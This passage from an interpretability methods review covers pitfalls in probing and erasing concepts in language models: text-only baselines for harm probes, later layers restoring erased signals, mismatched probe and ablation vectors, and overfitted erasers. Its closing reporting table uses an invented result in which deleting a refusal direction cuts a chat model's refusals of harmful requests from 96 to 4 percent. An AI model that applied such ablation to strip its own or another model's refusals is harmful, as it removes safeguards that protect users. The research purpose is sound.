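Matched prompts make it harder for a probe to succeed through vocabulary alone. XSTest contains safe prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and unsafe prompts with the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted harm probes on XSTest in four base models. Each test used one type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart, both excluded from fitting.

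Tsatsos also fitted classifiers using only the text. The final row of the table gives the AUC of the best one, which used sequences of three to five characters. The last column shows how the same kinds of classifier, fitted on XSTest, performed on prompts from OR-Bench, a different collection of toxic requests and benign ones that sound harmful.

| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
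| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 |

The probes clearly beat the text-only classifier on XSTest, but their margin on OR-Bench ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. At their default cut-off, the probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench's benign but alarming prompts, compared with at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. OR-Bench's labels come from a moderation process that could have made mistakes, so some of the flagged prompts may in fact be harmful.

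For ΔAUC, the text-only score is a more useful reference point than 0.5. If an ablation lowered the Llama probe's AUC on XSTest from 0.908 to 0.728, the probe would keep more than half of its advantage over 0.5. But a classifier that uses only the text also scores 0.728, so the remaining score would be no evidence that the activations still contain anything beyond simple textual cues.

This reference point depends on how good the text classifier is. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses stronger ones, including a classifier on sentence embeddings, which capture more of a sentence's meaning than word counts do. The probes predicted which capabilities a query calls for. On 220 queries with misleading wording, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got every label right 60 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the best text-only classifier. On ordinary queries the gap was much smaller, at 94 percent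 to 86 percent. Probes can therefore detect more than surface cues, though an easy test set may not show it.

A poor score on a held-out source doesn't show which cue was responsible. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites work by Fomin in which classifiers for malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUC (out of 100) when tested on a collection held out from the training data. Fomin suspected features that identify the collection, but they did not causally account for the loss.

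### Later layers can restore a deleted signal

Suppose researchers delete a direction at layer 10 and find a high AUC at layer 20. The deletion may have missed the concept, or later layers may have rebuilt it from what remained.

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) measured the second possibility in detail in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*. They studied AION-1, an astronomy model that receives brightness measurements and images of galaxies as tokens. Like many language models, it is a transformer with a residual stream. They used LEACE to erase a galaxy's spatial extent, meaning how widely its light is spread, from the output of the first of 12 blocks. They then ran the rest of the model and fitted new probes at every later stage, both for spatial extent and for redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance.

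The scores in the table are R², the share of the variation that a probe explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The control erasure used randomly shuffled values of spatial extent.

| Stage | Spatial extent, unedited | Spatial extent, erased | Redshift, unedited | Redshift, erased | Redshift, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
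| After attention in block 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

After the erasure, linear probes at block 1 could no longer read spatial extent, but a single attention step made it almost as readable as before. This was possible because the erasure guaranteed only that the average over a galaxy's 585 tokens had no linear relation to spatial extent, so individual tokens could still carry the information.

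Attention can recover information that is lost when activations are averaged over tokens. Suppose one coordinate is 1 at the first token and −1 at the second if a galaxy is large, and the reverse if it is small. The average is 0 for every galaxy, so a probe on the average has an AUC of 0.5. If an attention head gives the first token a weight of 0.75 and the second a weight of 0.25, its output is 0.5 for large galaxies and −0.5 for small ones, so a probe on that output can reach an AUC of 1.

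Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know whether AION-1 recomputed the original signal or formed a different one. The redshift scores suggest that the restored signal wasn't a full substitute. After the attention step in block 2, the erasure seemed to have barely lowered the redshift score, but by the end of the encoder the loss had grown to about 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the control. The later blocks had added less information about redshift than they normally do. A high score for the erased property therefore didn't show that the rest of the model could use it as before.

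Researchers should fit new probes at the deletion site and at several later layers to detect rebuilding. If the AUC is near 0.5 at the deletion site but high later, this suggests that later layers restored the concept, perhaps from other token positions. If the AUC is also high at the deletion site, the deletion didn't remove the concept. A probe at a later layer alone, such as layer 20, can't distinguish these cases because its score would be the same in both.

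Concept scrubbing erases the concept at every layer, so later layers have less opportunity to restore it. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies it to syntactic information in models trained on translation and semantic parsing, then checks the encoder's last layer with a linear probe. In almost all conditions, the probe labelled every word correctly in 0 percent of test sentences.

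Whole-sentence accuracy can miss syntactic information that remains. If a probe labeled 70 percent of words correctly and its errors were independent, it would get every word right in only about one of every 200 15-word sentences. Comparing per-word accuracy with guessing would have been a better test.

### When the probe and the ablation use different vectors

The way software returns activations can also produce a high score. Jiang found that standard model code doesn't always return the vector that an ablation changes. A Mamba block returns its output separately from the residual stream, and the stream it returns doesn't yet include that output, so a researcher who saves only the stream misses that block's output. The saved vector differs from the correct one by 31 percent of its length in the middle of the model and by more than 90 percent at either end.

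Suppose the researcher deletes a direction from the stream after a single block, but probes that block's output as it was before the deletion. The probe never receives the edited vector, so ΔAUC is exactly zero even if the deletion removed the concept completely.

The last layer needs care because, in Pythia, the final vector in the standard list of hidden states comes after the final normalisation, while ablating the last block changes the vector before that step. Tsatsos found the same arrangement in the code for Qwen2 and Llama.

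Normalisation can put back a component that an ablation set to zero. In the first section's example, deleting r = (0.6, 0.8) left the vectors (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), which have no component along r. A common form of normalisation divides each vector by its root mean square, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. With gains of 1 and 2, the vectors become (1.13, −1.70) and (−1.13, 1.70). Their components along r are now −0.68 and 0.68, so the deleted direction seems to separate the two examples.

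A simple check is to calculate h·r on the exact vectors the probe receives. After an ordinary ablation at that site, h·r should be zero for every example, apart from rounding error. Jiang avoids a mismatch between the edited and probed vectors by using the same code to read and edit the vector immediately after each block.

Rescaling can cause a related mistake. Suppose researchers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe. To apply the probe's weights to the original activations, they must divide each weight by the same standard deviation. If two coordinates have equal fitted weights but standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, the first ends up with 100 times the weight of the second. The resulting direction can lie almost entirely along coordinates that barely vary, so deleting it removes very little.

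This may be what happened in the fine-tuned Mamba model whose probe direction had no more variance than a random one. Deleting that direction lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.02 percent, while erasing a larger subspace destroyed nearly all of it. Jiang interprets the result of deleting a single direction only if that direction has at least three times the variance of a random one.

The size of an edit also matters when researchers compare models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that steering Qwen3 models with the same raw coefficient changed their activations by 12 to 27 percent of their length, depending on the model. Larger models appeared easier to steer when the comparison used raw coefficients, a fixed layer and one particular measure of the effect, but the trend was no longer significant once they corrected any one of those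 choices. An ablation has no coefficient to set, but the share of an activation's length that it removes is just as easy to report.

### Separate examples for the eraser and the probe

As the face photographs showed, a linear erasure is exact only on the examples used to fit it. In a forum discussion of concept removal, researchers reported that a new linear classifier scored at chance when they trained it on those examples, but above chance when they trained it on different examples from the same distribution. The chance score followed from the algebra, so it didn't show how well the erasure would work on new data.

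The size of the problem depends on how accurately the fitting examples locate the difference between the class means. Suppose the classes are Gaussian, with equal noise in m directions and n fitting examples per class. If d is the true separation, the cosine c between the estimated and true mean differences is approximately given by

c² ≈ d² / (d² + 2m/n)

The term 2m/n is the expected squared length of the error in the estimate, divided by the noise variance. Deleting the estimated direction leaves a separation of d√(1 − c²), as before. The table shows the best AUC a linear probe could then reach on new examples, for a concept with d = 3 (AUC 0.983 before deletion) and noise in 100 directions.

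| Fitting examples per class | Best AUC on new examples after erasure |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.865 |
| 600 | 0.656 |
| 6,000 | 0.551 |

In all three cases, a logistic regression refitted on the examples used to fit the eraser would have an AUC of 0.5. In the case with 60 examples per class, a researcher who then used fresh data might attribute the AUC of 0.865 to a second copy of the concept, when the cause was a poorly estimated direction.

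Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, fitted each eraser on 120 examples, trained a new probe on 40 and tested it on another 40, with different questions in each set. They studied seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, in three chat models. Average AUC fell from 0.928 to 0.730 after LEACE, while deleting a random direction left it at 0.927. Removing twenty INLP directions reduced it only to 0.752.

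The small number of fitting examples is a likely reason LEACE left so much readable, though new questions might also express the traits differently. Researchers can test this by fitting the eraser on more examples. If the AUC keeps falling toward 0.5, the eraser's imprecision caused much of the remaining readability. If researchers delete a behavioural direction instead, the AUC should level off above 0.5, at a value that depends on the angle between that direction and the mean difference.

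Choosing a neuron, direction or layer on the test data creates a similar bias. In one model Wu and colleagues studied, the neurons most selective for a concept separated it from others by about 6 standard deviations on the data used to select them, but by about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the selected neurons did worse than neurons chosen the same way for made-up concepts.

### A reporting table

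The table below lists what readers need to check a result for these faults. The entries describe an imaginary chat model with 32 blocks.

| Item | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Concept label | Harmful or benign, according to two human raters |
| Behaviour label | Whether the reply is a refusal, according to the same raters |
| Evaluation data | 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests in matched pairs, from sources not used for fitting |
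| Fitting data | 2,000 requests for the refusal direction and 2,000 others for the probes |
| Site of removal | Residual stream after block 14, at every token |
| Site of reading | The edited vector after block 14, at the request's last token |
| Component left along the deleted direction | 0 for every example |
| Share of activation length removed | 6 percent on average |
| AUC before removal | 0.946 |
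| Frozen AUC after removal | 0.921 (ΔAUC −0.025) |
| Refitted AUC after removal | 0.938 (ΔAUC −0.008) |
| 95% interval for the refitted ΔAUC | −0.014 to −0.002, from redrawn fitting and evaluation examples |
| Equivalence margin | 0.02, chosen before the experiment |
| Refitted AUC after block 24 | 0.951 before removal, 0.945 after |
| Text-only baseline | AUC of 0.741 |
| Behaviour change | Refusals of harmful requests fell from 96 to 4 percent |
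| Random control | Over 20 random directions, an average ΔAUC of −0.001 and a refusal rate of 95 percent |

Before ablation, the frozen and refitted probes are the same probe, so one AUC is enough. The interval excludes zero, so the ablation reduced readability, but the whole interval lies above −0.02. The refitted AUC is also far above the text-only baseline.

The invented result supports this conclusion: "After we deleted the refusal direction, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96 percent to 4 percent. But a refitted linear probe at block 14 separated harmful from benign requests almost as well as before: its AUC fell by less than our margin of 0.02."

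The measurements in the table do not support the claim that the model still knows these requests are harmful and has only stopped acting on that knowledge, because none of them tests whether the model uses the information the probe detects.
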